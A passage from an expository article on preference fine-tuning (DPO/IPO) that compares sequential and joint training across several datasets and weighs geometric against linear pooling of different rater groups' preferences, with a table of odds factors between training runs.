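The formula also applies to a model that trains on one dataset after another, using the result of each stage as the reference for the next. If every stage reaches its optimum, each one multiplies the odds between two responses by a factor that doesn't depend on its place in the sequence, so the order doesn't matter. To test this, Tamine and colleagues trained four small models, from SmolLM-135M to Phi-3.5-mini, on sequences of three, six and nine datasets. They used IPO, a relative of DPO, and compared the log-odds between the better and worse responses in 512 held-out pairs.

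In every case, the calculated log-odds differed from the trained model's by at most twice as much as two training runs with different random seeds differed from each other. Changing the order of the datasets also made at most this much difference. Tests with DPO on two of the models gave similar results.

Most developers would mix the datasets and train on all of them together. Tamine and colleagues compared this with sequential training on SmolLM-135M. Converting their log-odds into odds gives:

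| Datasets | Typical factor between repeated runs | Typical factor between sequential and joint training | Pairs ranked differently by sequential and joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.2% |
| 9 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0% |

Joint and sequential training usually favor the same response, but they differ more as the number of datasets grows. This check doesn't compare joint training with the calculated scores, so it is only indirect evidence that a jointly trained model can be rebuilt from those scores.

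The middle columns also show how imprecise training is. With nine datasets, training the same small model again on the same data typically changed the odds between two responses by a factor of 2.5. A developer who relies on a pooling formula to give a response 15% of the time rather than 33% would need to check the trained model, because the odds for those two probabilities differ by a factor of only 2.8.

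The nine datasets contain different prompts from one larger collection, UltraFeedback, so they don't record conflicting answers to the same prompt. A formula that works for them could still fail for groups that want opposite things, because strong opposing preferences would require larger changes to the model and training errors could matter more.

### Average scores and people's shares

All the comparisons of training methods use average scores, which don't measure how often a model gives each group's preferred response to a given prompt. Suppose one policy gives group 1's favourite response on half of the prompts and group 2's favourite on the other half, while a second policy picks between the two favourites at random on every prompt. If the groups care equally about all the prompts, both policies earn the same average rewards, but only the second has a chance of giving either group's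 favourite on every prompt.

High scores also depend on what the reward model counts as good. Lee and colleagues asked a MAESTRO model which animals one can hunt for fun. With full weight on helpfulness, it listed deer and ducks, and with full weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. The refusal helps the method cover the full range of trade-offs. Only people who care about safety can say whether they would want a model to refuse this question, but the study's scores all came from automatic reward models.

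None of these studies compares the geometric pool with the linear pool on raters who disagree. PRISM would make such a test fairly easy, because a developer could sample from the linear pool by choosing one reward policy at random for each response. The developer would train a policy for each group of raters, sample many responses to the same prompts and count how often each group's favourites and the compromises appear. In the running example, the geometric pool gives the compromise 49% of the time and the linear pool 19%, so a hundred responses would distinguish them if both policies were exact. With real models, the developer would also have to repeat the training several times, since chance differences between runs could be nearly as large as the difference between the pools.
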